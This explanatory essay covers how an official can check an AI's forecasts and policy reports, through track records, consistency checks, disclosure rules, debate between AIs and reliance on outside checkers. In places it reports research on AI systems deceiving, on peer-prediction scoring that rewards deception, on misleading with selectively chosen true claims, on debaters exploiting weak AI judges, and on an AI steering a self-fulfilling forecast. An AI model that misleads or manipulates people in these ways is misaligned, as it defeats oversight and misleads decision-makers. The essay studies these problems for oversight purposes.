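Suppose police record 150 injuries. If injuries happen independently and at a steady average rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution, in which the chance of counting *k* events when λ are expected is λ<sup>*k*</sup>*e*<sup>−λ</sup>/*k*!. The chance of exactly 150 is about 2.3% if the AI's forecast of 140 is right and 0.23% if the sceptic's 180 is right. The ratio is

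(140/180)<sup>150</sup> × *e*<sup>40</sup> ≈ 10,

so the count favours the AI's forecast by about 10 to 1. An official who had considered the two forecasts equally likely should now be 91% confident in the AI's, if one of them must be right. If she had thought the sceptic four times as likely to be right, she should be 71% confident in the AI's.

But when the official tried alternative analyses, the median was a fall of 14%, which implies about 161 injuries. A count of 150 is almost exactly as likely under that forecast as under the AI's, so after a year's wait she still can't tell whether 25% or 14% is closer. The count is 20% below the old average. *Ok I reread that classic paper by Paul Meehl* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, recommends treating a model as something to improve continually, with small falsifications along the way. Here that would mean revising the estimate instead of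 choosing between the two forecasts.

The 10 to 1 ratio is also too high, because real injury counts vary more than a Poisson distribution allows. A mild winter or a rise in fuel prices changes the underlying rate for the whole year. The negative binomial distribution is a common way to allow for this, because it lets the rate vary. If the rate typically varies by 10% from year to year, the ratio drops to about 2.3. At 20%, it drops to about 1.3, and the count provides almost no evidence. The official should therefore estimate this variation from earlier years before she sees the result. Counting injuries in similar towns with the old limit also helps, because a mild winter would affect those towns too.

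### Why one success proves little

The usual measure of accuracy for forecasts like those in the table is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. If there are 150 injuries, the AI scores (0.95 − 1)<sup>2</sup> = 0.0025 on the first prediction and the sceptic scores 0.88.

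An overconfident forecaster could easily have done as well on that one question. Suppose an AI says 95% about events that happen only half the time. It scores 0.0025 on half of them and 0.90 on the rest, an average of 0.45, which is much worse than always answering 50%. One question isn't enough to detect this overconfidence. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, a post in the newsletter *Telling the Future*, estimates that it takes about 100 separate questions to distinguish consistently accurate forecasters from lucky ones. Forecasts for ten towns that share the same weather would not count as ten separate questions.

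A long record can also reflect other people's work. ForecastBench, a running test of AI forecasters, includes questions from prediction markets, where people bet on events and the price serves as a probability. The forecasters are given that price. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that 442 of the 527 forecasters tested by August 2026 had scored worse than they would have by copying the price, and that none had clearly beaten it after allowing for the number of tests. An AI could therefore score respectably on these questions just by copying the price, so the official should compare its record with a forecast that anyone could have made.

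A good record on near-term questions also doesn't show whom to believe about the distant future. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people about threats to humanity. Some were subject experts and others were superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups were about equally accurate on 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025. That result gives little reason to prefer either group's view of the longer-term risks.

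### Testing on events the AI already knows about

Testing the AI on past events is faster than waiting for new ones, but the AI may already have access to the results. If it is asked to "predict" injuries in a city that lowered its speed limit in 2022, it may have read the results during training or may find them with a web search. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) point out in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* that such tests are hard to trust without clear information about a model's training data.

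Researchers can reduce the problem by using only recent questions. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, tested a forecaster on questions published after its training data ended, and limited its searches to news from before each question appeared. If the police hold unpublished records from some towns that have already changed their limits, the official can also get the AI's predictions first and then check them against those records, which takes days instead of a year.

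### Forecasts that change the outcome

Publishing a forecast can make it wrong. Suppose there would be 180 injuries without a published forecast, but police respond to one with extra patrols, which prevent one injury for every five forecast. If an AI publishes a forecast of 180, the patrols prevent 36 injuries and 144 occur. Researchers call forecasts that affect the outcome performative. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, suggest considering fixed points, which are forecasts that remain accurate after people react to them. Here the fixed point is 150, because the patrols it prompts prevent 30 of the 180 injuries.

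Sometimes there are several fixed points. If a widely trusted AI predicts that a bank will fail, savers may withdraw their money and cause the failure. If it predicts that the bank will survive, they may leave their money in, and the bank survives. Either forecast would come true, so an AI judged only on accuracy could decide whether the bank fails. Popper's lecture begins with a line from Anthony Trollope about a man who predicts disaster and then does his best to bring it about. An AI that both predicts a policy's results and helps carry it out would have the same opportunity.

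For a test, the official can keep the forecast from anyone who could affect the result, including the police officers who record injuries. The supplier can publish a hash of the forecast in advance to prove later that nobody altered it. However, a forecast meant to warn people can't be kept secret.

### The policy that nobody tried

At the end of the year, the official will know how many injuries the ten towns had with the new limit, but not how many they would have had with the old one. Similarly, as Fluri and colleagues note, if a court jails a suspect because an AI predicts they will commit another crime, nobody can check the prediction.

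An evaluator who asks the AI for one forecast if a policy goes ahead and another if it doesn't would be wrong to treat the difference as the policy's effect. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) uses mask mandates to explain why. Suppose a mild and a severe wave of a disease are equally likely, and would kill 100,000 and 300,000 people without a mandate. A mandate prevents a fifth of the deaths in either case, but the government introduces one in only 10% of mild waves and 90% of severe ones. A perfectly informed forecaster would then expect 224,000 deaths with a mandate and 120,000 without. Both forecasts are right, but comparing them makes the mandate appear to increase deaths, because the government mostly introduces it in severe waves.

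Karger and colleagues recommend asking instead what would happen if the government introduced the policy immediately, with everything else unchanged. This is the right question, but only one of the two forecasts, with the policy or without it, can ever be compared with a real count. A ministry that controls the timing can do better by randomly choosing ten of twenty willing towns to change first. The other ten then show roughly what would have happened in those towns under the old limit.

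### Scoring forecasters against each other

When nobody will ever observe the answer, researchers can still reward forecasters for agreeing with other well-informed people. Karger and colleagues propose reciprocal scoring, in which organisers divide forecasters with good records into separate groups and pay each person according to how closely they predict another group's median forecast. If everyone expects the others to work hard and report honestly, the best strategy is to do the same. But the method also rewards people who all give the same lazy answer, such as zero, so it depends on some forecasters whom the others know to be conscientious.

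Karger and colleagues tested the method on questions whose answers could later be checked. They asked 1,284 people to forecast things like the weather and oil prices a few weeks ahead, and randomly assigned them to three groups. The first group could win prizes for accuracy, the second for matching a panel of superforecasters, and the third by random draw. On the main measure, the first two groups were about equally accurate, and both beat the third. On a second measure, which included how uncertain people said they were, rewarding people for matching the panel worked slightly less well than rewarding accuracy.

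In the summer of 2020, before that experiment, the researchers asked two teams, each of about a dozen strong forecasters, how 13 policies would affect US deaths from Covid-19. The teams worked separately but ranked the policies very similarly (a correlation of 0.83 for 2020). Yet their combined forecast of total deaths that year, made in August, was 280,000, and the actual number was about 379,000. This shows that independent teams can agree closely and make the same large error, though it doesn't show that their policy ranking was wrong.

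Peer prediction applies a similar idea to answers in general. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, had several AI systems answer the same question and used a much weaker model to score them. An answer earns points if reading it helps the weak model predict what another system answered. If the weak model gives the other system's answer a 20% chance before reading the first answer and 40% after, the score is ln(0.4/0.2), or about 0.69. The weak model doesn't have to judge who is right. The theory is that honest, informative answers reflect the same facts, so they help predict each other.

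Qiu and colleagues trained a model to deceive, then used peer-prediction scores from a model about one-sixtieth its size to train it to be truthful again, which restored most of its lost accuracy. Asking the small model directly which answers were good worked less well. But the correlation between scores and accuracy varied greatly by subject, from 0.82 in biology and 0.80 in mathematics to 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. In one experiment with four participants, the method rewarded deception when at least half of them were deceptive, although it worked better with a smaller scoring model.

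Many public questions are more like questions in the humanities than in mathematics, so the official would find it hard to rely on peer prediction. AI systems trained on similar data may also share mistakes, and shared mistakes help predict other systems' answers just as well as facts do.

### Checking whether the answers fit together

An evaluator can also look for contradictions between forecasts. If an AI gives a 70% chance of fewer than 160 injuries and a 45% chance of 160 or more, the total is 115%, so at least one figure is wrong. If the AI would pay 70 cents for a ticket worth €1 in the first case and 45 cents for one worth €1 in the second, a trader could sell it both tickets for €1.15 and pay out exactly €1 whatever happened. This guaranteed profit is called a Dutch book, and its size measures how inconsistent the forecasts are.

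In 2023 Fluri and colleagues proposed consistency checks as a way to find errors in systems too capable for people to judge. They tested Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that plays far better than any human. In positions without pawns, rotating or reflecting the board makes no difference to who should win, but in 0.6% of 200,000 such positions it changed the program's evaluation by more than 0.25 on a scale from −1 (loss) to 1 (win). An amateur can see that at least one of the two evaluations must be wrong. They also asked GPT-4, then a leading language model, for the probabilities of an event and its opposite, which should add up to 100%. In 11% of cases the total was off by more than 20 points. In a test of bail decisions, an older model, GPT-3.5-turbo, gave inconsistent answers for 78 of 1,560 suspects, refusing bail on the original record but granting it when the researchers made the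 suspect's criminal record worse.

Later studies tested whether more consistent forecasters are also more accurate. Paleka and colleagues ran ten consistency checks on a range of AI forecasters. On one set of questions, violations of a rule about conditional probabilities had a correlation of 0.92 with Brier scores, so forecasters that followed the rule more closely tended to be more accurate. Other checks were of little use for predicting accuracy, and a forecaster can pass three of the ten by always answering 50%. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) asked 15 models about stock prices and found that ranking them by consistency gave nearly the same order as ranking them by accuracy (a correlation of 0.91).

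These correlations may not last once developers train models to pass the checks. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted forecasts to remove contradictions, accuracy did not reliably improve. Yuan and colleagues did better by training a model to reconcile related forecasts using the reasoning behind them, which reduced inconsistency by 82 to 90% and improved the Brier score by 9.3%. But a language model without that training removed every contradiction the researchers measured and made the Brier score 4% worse.

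Consistency is complete but far from sound, in the sense used for other checks, because correct probabilities are always consistent but false ones can be too. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of a forecaster who is certain that every share price will rise by exactly 150%, which is absurd but consistent.

The official can still use such checks on claims that won't be settled in her lifetime. Suppose the AI gives a 40% chance that lower speed limits will have saved at least 1,000 lives by 2080 and a 30% chance that they will have saved at least 500. Saving 1,000 lives includes saving 500, so the first probability can't be higher than the second, and she can send the forecast back without knowing anything about roads. If the AI then swaps the two numbers, the contradiction is gone, but she has no new evidence about how many lives the limits will save.

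## Finding what a report made of true statements leaves out

An AI's report can lead the official to a false conclusion even when every statement in it is true, the AI's forecasts are consistent, and its calculations can be reproduced. The checks described so far mostly test the information the AI selected for her.

Suppose the AI knows of 100 sound findings about lower speed limits, half of them evidence that the limits save lives and half evidence that they don't. Its report cites ten, all favourable, and the official confirms all ten. If each finding independently changes the odds by a factor of 1.5, the 100 findings cancel out and should leave her undecided. The ten she has read multiply the odds by 1.5<sup>10</sup>, or about 58, which raises her confidence that the limits save lives from 50% to 98%.

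Her mistake is to treat the ten findings as a random sample. If half of the 100 findings were favourable, ten drawn at random would all be favourable only about once in 1,700 draws, so such a draw would be strong evidence that most of the findings were favourable. But an AI that picks its evidence can cite ten favourable findings whenever ten exist, even if the other 90 contradict them.

### Paltering

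*Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2017) defines paltering as the active use of true statements to create a false impression. A palterer causes another person's mistake, while someone who lies by omission only fails to correct it. For example, in January 1998 Bill Clinton told an interviewer that "there is not a sexual relationship" with Monica Lewinsky, which was true because the relationship had ended months earlier.

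In one of their experiments, 550 people imagined selling a used car that had twice failed to start. A buyer asked whether it had ever had problems. Some participants could either admit the problems or deny them, and 55% chose the lie. Others could either admit them or reply, truthfully, that the car had just started without trouble in severe cold. In this second group, 71% chose the misleading reply, although it gave a 60% chance of a sale and the lie gave 80%.

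In another experiment, 80 students played landowners negotiating with a trained buyer who planned a commercial development, which made the land much more valuable. On average, sellers would accept $53.6 million when the buyer admitted the plan and $45.2 million when the buyer falsely claimed to be planning homes. Paltering worked about as well as lying, since sellers would accept $46.5 million when the buyer said only that the firm had always built homes before.

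Harvard later found that one of the paper's five authors, Francesca Gino, had committed research misconduct in other work, which Gino denies. On Many Co-Authors' *Living #49*, a page about who collected the paper's data, three of her four co-authors say that Gino did not collect the data for these two experiments, and the fourth does not know.

In both experiments, the misleading reply did not answer the question. If the official asks whether injuries rose in any city and the AI replies with a list of cities where they fell, she should ask again.

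### Five ways to mislead with the truth

The simplest way to mislead with true statements is to leave some out. In 2008 Erick Turner and colleagues compared published trials of 12 antidepressants with the records of the US drug regulator. The regulator considered 38 of 74 trials positive, and journals had published 37 of those. Of the other 36 trials, 22 were never published, 11 were published as if they had succeeded, and only three were published as failures. A doctor who read every published trial would have thought that 94% had succeeded, when the regulator's figure for all the trials was 51%.

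A report can also mislead with true statements by choosing a convenient baseline or period. People who doubted global warming often pointed out that temperatures had barely risen since 1998, an exceptionally hot year. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change reported in 2013 that temperatures rose by only 0.05°C per decade over the 15 years from 1998, but by 0.14°C per decade over the 15 years from 1996.

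A number can also mislead without its denominator. On 15 August 2021, 301 of the 515 patients with severe Covid in Israeli hospitals were fully vaccinated. This made the vaccine look useless, but most Israelis were vaccinated. The biostatistician Jeffrey Morris calculated that there were about 5 severe cases per 100,000 vaccinated people and 16 per 100,000 unvaccinated. Even this comparison understated the benefit, because vaccinated people were older on average. Among people under 50, the rate was about 92% lower for the vaccinated than for the unvaccinated, and among older people it was 85% lower.

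Emphasis can do harm even when all the facts are available. In 1995 British women heard that some newer contraceptive pills doubled the risk of dangerous blood clots. The risk had risen from roughly 1 in 7,000 to 2 in 7,000. Many women stopped taking the pill, although pregnancy carries a higher risk of clots than those pills did. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and colleagues cite an estimate of 13,000 additional abortions in England and Wales the next year.

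A writer can imply a cause without stating one. In 2021 the *Chicago Tribune* ran a headline that began "A healthy doctor died two weeks after getting a COVID vaccine". According to MIT Sloan's *Misleading COVID-19 headlines from mainstream sources did more harm on Facebook* (2024), the article acknowledged that the cause of death was uncertain, but most people who saw the headline on Facebook probably never opened the article. The headline received 54.9 million views, more than six times as many as all the vaccine stories that Facebook's fact-checkers had flagged as misinformation combined.

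Allen, Watts and Rand (2024), in *Quantifying the impact of misinformation and vaccine-skeptical content on Facebook*, estimated how much such stories changed people's intention to get vaccinated. They tested headlines from 130 stories in experiments with 18,725 people in total, and found that the effect depended on how strongly a headline suggested that the vaccine was harmful. They used these results to predict the effect of 13,206 links that circulated on Facebook in early 2021, and combined the predictions with the number of views. According to CIDRAP's news summary, *Study*, unflagged sceptical stories lowered the intention to get vaccinated by 2.28 percentage points per Facebook user, and flagged ones by 0.05 points. The flagged stories did more harm per view, but few people saw them.

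These totals are predictions based on survey answers, and some of the unflagged stories may have contained false statements that the fact-checkers missed. Still, if the estimates are even roughly right, removing every flagged story would have prevented very little of the harm.

### Facts, accuracy and persuasion by AI

AI systems can also mislead people with true statements. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked people to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then had a chatbot argue for or against it. About nine in ten of the theories were false. When GPT-4o argued for the theory, belief rose by 11.9 points on a 100-point scale. In a separate experiment, the researchers told it to argue for the theory using only accurate and truthful arguments. The share of clearly false claims fell from 22.8%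 to 5.9%, but belief still rose by 4.55 points.

Those remaining false claims are unlikely to explain the whole effect, because belief rose by about 5 points even in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims. The instruction was still useful, because it led the chatbot to abandon its assigned side in about 15% of the conversations and did not significantly weaken its arguments against conspiracy theories. In the other experiments, a second conversation that rebutted the false claims more than reversed the rise in belief. A report without false claims would be harder to correct in this way, because someone would first have to work out what was missing.

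The experiments on 707 political issues described earlier suggest why selection is so effective. Hackenburg and colleagues tested eight strategies and found that chatbots were most persuasive when told to provide facts and evidence. Each additional checkable claim was associated with a gain in persuasion of about 0.3 percentage points. Accuracy fell sharply for one version of GPT-4o, from 78% of claims to 62%. But the falsehoods don't seem to have caused the gain in persuasion, since telling a model to invent evidence did not make it more persuasive.

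Later experiments with 6,923 people support this. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, found that AI systems changed opinions by 4.6 points more than elite competitive debaters did. The AI systems made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited an AI to human typing speed and message length, it made about 12 and did no better than coached debaters. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, and the number of accurate claims explained 75%. People's sense that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how much of what they heard was inaccurate.

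The groups also differed in other ways, so the correlation doesn't prove that the number of claims caused the difference. The effects faded from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, but an official may decide within days of reading a report. An AI that knows hundreds of true facts on one side of a question can probably persuade the official without inventing any.

The evaluator can't safely rely on an AI reviewer to find the omissions either. *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (Hu, He and colleagues, 2026) found that AI models often accepted conclusions that none of the true items they were shown established, even after a majority vote.

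### Why sceptical readers should force disclosure, and why they often can't

In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom published versions of an argument that selective reporting should defeat itself. Suppose the official knows that the AI has 100 findings, that it is trying to get her to lower the limit and that it can't fake a finding. When it shows her ten favourable findings, she assumes that the other 90 are unfavourable, since it would otherwise have shown them. The AI therefore does better to show an eleventh, then a twelfth, and so on until it has shown all 50 favourable findings. She then correctly assumes that the remaining 50 are unfavourable, without seeing them.

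The argument fails if she doesn't know how many findings exist. Ten favourable findings might be all the evidence there is or a tenth of it. If she assumes the worst, she will reject honest reports on questions that few people have studied. If she doesn't, a dishonest AI can leave out unfavourable findings and its report will look like one of those honest ones.

The economist Ronald Dye analysed this problem in 1985. Suppose products have quality scores spread evenly from 0 to 100. If buyers know that every seller has a test result, every seller except the worst gains by revealing it. Now suppose half the sellers have no result and buyers can't tell which. Sellers with scores below about 41 then keep quiet. The silent group consists of untested products, which average 50, and tested ones below 41, which average about 21. Buyers judge a silent seller by the average of the whole group, about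 41, so a seller with a score of 10 gains a lot by staying silent.

Real readers are also less suspicious than the theory requires. In laboratory experiments, Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin found that people were not suspicious enough when information was withheld, and that participants who had bad news to report often withheld it.

### Making omissions visible

The official can make the economists' argument work better by finding out what evidence exists. Before the AI writes its report, she and people on both sides of the debate agree on which databases to search, for which years, and which studies count. The AI then has to list everything the search finds, state which way each finding points, and give a reason for each one it sets aside. She draws her spot checks from this list instead of the report. In the example, a finding picked at random from the 100 would be missing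 from the report nine times out of ten.

Turner and colleagues could count the missing antidepressant trials only because companies had to register them with the regulator before they knew the results. Without such a register, a list built from published work has the same gaps. Random checks are also as unlikely to find a single decisive omission as a single flawed step.

The official can also set rules for numbers in advance. For example, she can require every percentage to come with the underlying counts and every trend to cover the longest period on record.

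She should also ask for the strongest opposing case, preferably from another company's AI that has not seen the first report, and look more closely at any fact that appears in only one report. But two reports of equal length can make lopsided evidence look balanced. If 90 findings point one way and ten the other, each report can still list ten, so she also needs the full list of findings.

A third remedy is to pay the supplier of a second AI for important omissions that the AI finds. Confirming that a study exists and that the report doesn't mention it is usually easy, but deciding whether it matters is harder. If false alarms cost nothing, the supplier will send thousands of trivial objections. Suppose the supplier must pay a €100 deposit with each objection, which is returned with a €900 reward if a panel agrees that the omission matters. The supplier then profits, on average, only from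 objections with more than a 10% chance of success. The official can test the second AI by removing important findings from a report she knows is complete and counting how many it finds.

The second AI may also mislead with true statements. It might complain that the report omits a study in which injuries rose, without mentioning that the city had doubled in size, so the first AI needs a chance to reply.

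### Debate between AIs

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) turned this exchange into a method for supervising AI. Two AI systems each answer a question and then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which gave the most true and useful information. Only one can win, so each has a reason to expose whatever the other leaves out. The method relies on the hope that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

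In one of their examples, two AIs debate where to go on holiday. One suggests Alaska and the other suggests Bali, which sounds warmer. The first points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. If the judge had decided after any of these statements, she might have been wrong. She sees only one line of argument out of all those that could be made about Alaska and Bali, but it is informative if each AI has picked its best reply.

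Irving and colleagues show that, in theory, a debate between two perfect debaters lets a judge with little computing power settle any problem that a computer could solve with a polynomial amount of memory. Interactive proofs can settle the same class of very hard problems, but they use coin tosses instead of an opponent.

One of their examples is counting primes. There are 50,847,534 primes below one billion. Suppose an AI claims there is one more. It must also state how many lie in each half of the range, and if those two figures add up to its total, at least one must be false. Its opponent picks a false one, the AI splits that half in two, and they repeat the process. After at most 30 rounds they are arguing about a single number, and the judge only has to test whether it is prime. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) adds that, for every problem debate can efficiently decide, the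 number of bits a judge must inspect grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size.

Irving and colleagues also ran an experiment that closely resembles paltering. Two programs saw a handwritten digit and made conflicting claims about which number it was. They took turns revealing single pixels to a judge, a simple image classifier. They could not lie about a pixel, but they could choose which ones to show. With six randomly chosen pixels, the judge identified 59.4% of the digits. When an honest and a dishonest program chose three pixels each, the honest one won 88.9% of the time.

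Two details of the experiment matter for reports. The honest program won only 74.4% of the time when the dishonest one did not have to commit to one false answer at the start. The dishonest program did best with claims such as calling a 5 an 8, probably because the programs could reveal only pixels that contained ink. The honest program could not show the judge an empty space where an 8 would have had a line.

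### Experiments with human judges

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views on Covid-19 and half with sceptical ones, to judge factual claims about the disease. After a debate between two AI systems, the share of correct judgements rose from 63.2% to 70.1%. With a single AI adviser, which argued for the right answer half the time, it went from 61.4% to 60.0%. People who started with the right answer were right only 49.3% of the time after an adviser argued for the wrong one. Debate helped both groups, but for the sceptics its advantage over a single adviser could have been due to chance.

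In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in experiments that asked 507 people about little-known developments in science and technology. About half began with a false belief about the general topic. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single adviser did not improve it. Still, 57.6% is not much better than the 50% expected from guessing between the two answers. Combining several judges' votes, weighted by their confidence, raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting judges discuss the debate with each other did not help further.

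Earlier results were mixed, but Carro and colleagues' review of them suggests that debate helps most when the debaters have information the judge lacks. This is encouraging for the official, whose problem is that the AI knows of evidence she hasn't seen. But in most of these experiments one debater was assigned the right answer, whereas in a real dispute both may be wrong.

### When debate fails

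A debate is limited by how well its judge can recognise a good reply. In Carro and colleagues' experiments with AI judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4% but lowered that of a small model, Gemma-3-4B, from 72.3% to 47.5%. In panels of identical AI judges, those in the minority gave up correct answers after discussion more often than wrong ones, though judges in more varied panels did the opposite. Carro and colleagues also cite work in which debaters trained against a weaker AI judge learned to exploit its errors. A ministry that replaces its human judges with a cheap model could therefore make its decisions worse.

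Debate also fails if the honest side can't find the flaw, as in the obfuscated arguments described earlier. It works better for questions that one decisive point can settle than for those that require weighing many weak ones. Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters state their confidence in each point, so that the opponent can attack overconfidence, but they admit that people often find such arguments hard to judge.

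For the 100 findings, the official can ask each AI how many there are on each side, much as in the debate about primes. If one claims 50 favourable findings and only five unfavourable ones, its opponent can win by naming a sixth. But neither AI can name a study it has never seen. If a city lowered its limit, saw injuries rise and never published the figures, both AIs will leave that result out.

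## Relying on checks that other people made

The official can run many of these checks herself or pay someone to run them. The bus driver in one of the towns can't do either, since he has no access to the police files and couldn't follow the code if he had it. He hears about the report in a short news item, which says that independent experts could check every figure. Whether this gives him good reason to believe the report's conclusion depends on who has actually checked it and what he can find out about them.

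### Reasons at second hand

Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, argued that a person can have good reasons to believe something without having evidence for it, if they have good reasons to believe that someone else has the evidence. For example, most people who believe that smoking causes lung cancer have never assessed a study of it. Hardwig thought that insisting on working everything out alone would be less rational, because it would leave them with cruder and less reliable beliefs.

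Experts depend on each other in the same way. One of Hardwig's examples is a particle physics paper with 99 authors. About 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting the data. Five groups analysed it, and one of them spent about 60 person-years on a third of the data. Many of the authors would not have known how the team arrived at a given number in the paper.

According to Hardwig, a chain of people relying on each other has to end with someone who has the evidence. With an AI's report there may be no such person, because nobody has read everything the AI read. The chain ends with an analyst who re-ran one calculation, a clerk who looked up some records and a statistician who tried other methods. The driver can reasonably rely on them for the parts they tested, but he has less reason to accept the overall conclusion unless somebody also checked how the parts fit together. He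 has more reason to trust the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, because the proof checkers covered every step.

### What an outsider can find out

Hardwig described the layperson's reliance on experts as blind. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, replied that laypeople can often find some evidence about whom to believe, and listed five sources of it. Goldman was writing about people choosing between two rival experts, as judges and jurors often must. All five sources become less useful when the expert is an AI.

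| Source of evidence | How it helps with human experts | Difficulty with an AI |
|---|---|---|
| The experts' arguments | One expert answers every objection and the other can't | A language model can write a fluent answer to any objection |
| Agreement from other experts | Several people reached the same view separately | Copies of one model tend to agree even when they are wrong |
| Other experts' appraisals, including qualifications | A medical degree shows that doctors judged the holder competent | Test scores mostly come from questions with known answers |
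| Interests and biases | People can ask who pays the expert | The supplier wants to sell the system, and training may have taught the model to please |
| Track record | Anyone can see whether a mechanic's repair worked | A new version may behave differently from the one that earned the record |

Goldman thought track records might be the best of these, because a claim that only experts can assess today may be easy for anyone to check later. Few people in 2000 could work out whether there would be an eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone standing there on the day can see whether there is one. Similarly, the driver can compare the AI's published forecast for the ten towns with the number of injuries a year later.

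Someone relying on a check can also find out who paid the checkers. Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of reports funded by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. Companies may fund research on more promising drugs, so the difference doesn't prove dishonesty, but it is a good reason not to let an AI's supplier choose and pay the people who check it.

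Anderson (2011), in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*, is more optimistic about ordinary citizens. Anderson wants them to judge whether a scientist has the relevant expertise, is honest and responds to critics, and then whether the trustworthy experts agree. Someone with a high-school education and a web browser could do this for climate change in 2011. A simple search led to a survey of scientific papers, of which 75% accepted that humans were warming the planet, 25% took no position and none disagreed. Many Americans still doubted that humans were responsible, which Anderson attributes partly to irresponsible media and to people's tendency to distrust experts whose findings conflict with their values.

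Anderson ranks expertise by credentials such as degrees, publications and prizes. The driver can use these to judge the people who checked the report, but not the AI. Another of Anderson's warning signs, a refusal to share data or methods, is easier to apply, because a newspaper can find out whether the supplier has released the data and code. However, only a refusal without good reason counts, and the driver can't tell whether privacy law really prevents the police from releasing their files.

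Anderson also distrusts people who keep repeating a claim after someone has refuted it. In Anderson's example, a man who rejects evolution says there are no transitional fossils, hears a detailed account of how whales evolved, and repeats his claim. If he had answered that two of the fossils were reptiles, he would have been wrong, but a layperson could not have faulted the form of his reply. An AI can keep producing replies of that kind, so this test will rarely expose an untrustworthy AI.

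### Fields where only experts can recognise experts

In some fields, outsiders may have almost no basis for judging who is an expert. Nguyen, in *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, calls a field a cognitive island if people need expertise in it to recognise its experts. Aeronautical engineering is not one, because everyone can see that planes rarely crash, which gives people a reason to trust the profession's licences. Outsiders can't test particle physics directly in this way, but nuclear engineers depend on it and everyone can see that reactors work. Nguyen thinks ethics and the arts are probably islands, and macroeconomics might be one.

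People have to choose experts on an island by their own judgement of the subject. If that judgement is poor, they are likely to choose advisers who share their mistakes, and the advice will reinforce those mistakes. This can happen even to careful and honest people. Libertarians and progressives may agree on who counts as an economist and still trust different economists. AI could make this worse, since a minister who dislikes one system's answer can easily ask others until one agrees.

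Nguyen thinks experts can still be useful on islands, because someone with some knowledge can recognise a person who knows more, for instance by noticing that the other person's arguments regularly change their own mind. The driver might therefore get help from a statistics teacher he knows, who couldn't have done the analysis but can tell which of its critics make sense.

Checkable outputs can also give outsiders a test in fields that lacked one. Nguyen gives number theory as an example of such a field, because outsiders can't tell a good proof from mechanically generated garbage. Today they can run a proof checker, and they need experts only to confirm the formal statement. Re-running code helps outsiders less with the speed-limit report. Anyone can see whether two numbers match, but judging which analyses were reasonable takes training, and even trained reviewers often disagreed in the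 study of AI agents with opposing opinions.

### How much a second check adds

Suppose the driver thinks the report is 70% likely to be right. He then learns that a team has checked it, using a method that passes 95% of true reports and 20% of false ones. If the report passes, the odds that it is right rise by a factor of 0.95/0.20 = 4.75, from 7:3 to about 11:1, so he should be about 92% confident. If a second team with an equally good method passes it too, and the two teams' errors are unrelated, he should be about 98% confident.

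If the second team makes the same errors as the first, its approval adds nothing and he should stay at 92%. Goldman proves this with the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Once someone knows the guru's opinion, hearing the same from a thousand followers gives them no further evidence. More generally, if *X* and *Y* are two checkers, *Y*'s approval supports a claim that *X* has already approved only if

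*P*(*Y* approves | *X* approves, claim true) > *P*(*Y* approves | *X* approves, claim false).

*Y*'s approval can be worthless even if *Y* doesn't always copy *X*. If *Y* approves 80% of the true claims that *X* approves and 80% of the false ones, its approval adds no evidence to *X*'s. Goldman therefore warns against simply counting experts. Agreement between two teams that each collected their own injury data could be better evidence than agreement among twenty that all used the same police records.

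AI checkers from the same model family probably share some mistakes, so they are likely to fall somewhere between followers and independent experts. Suppose a second model from the family would pass 99% of the true reports that the first passed, but also 80% of the false ones. Its approval would raise the driver's confidence only from 92% to 93%. A ministry would give a false impression by announcing that five AI systems had approved the report if all five were versions of one model.

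The ministry can measure how much two checkers' mistakes overlap by planting errors in 100 reports. If each checker passes 20 of these reports and their mistakes are unrelated, both should pass about 4 of the same ones. If both pass 18 of the same ones, the second checker adds very little, because it catches only 2 of the 20 errors that the first missed. Using another company's model may help, since agents from different companies tended to make different choices in the stock market experiment. Goldman's account also suggests giving the second checker a separate way to reach the answer, such as the raw data without the first verdict, or having it look for objections that the first one missed.

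### When a check is only possible

The driver heard only that experts *could* check the report. Hardwig pointed out that scientists repeat each other's experiments only if the result is important and something about it seems wrong. Most checkable findings therefore go unchecked.

People who don't check a report themselves can still have reason to trust it if somebody else would probably have found and announced any serious fault. Nguyen borrows an example from the philosopher Sanford Goldberg, who knows that no meteor hit a major city yesterday because he would have heard about it. Silence about a report is similar evidence only if experts have access to the data and code, several of them can look independently, they have some reward for finding faults, and the public hears about the faults they find.

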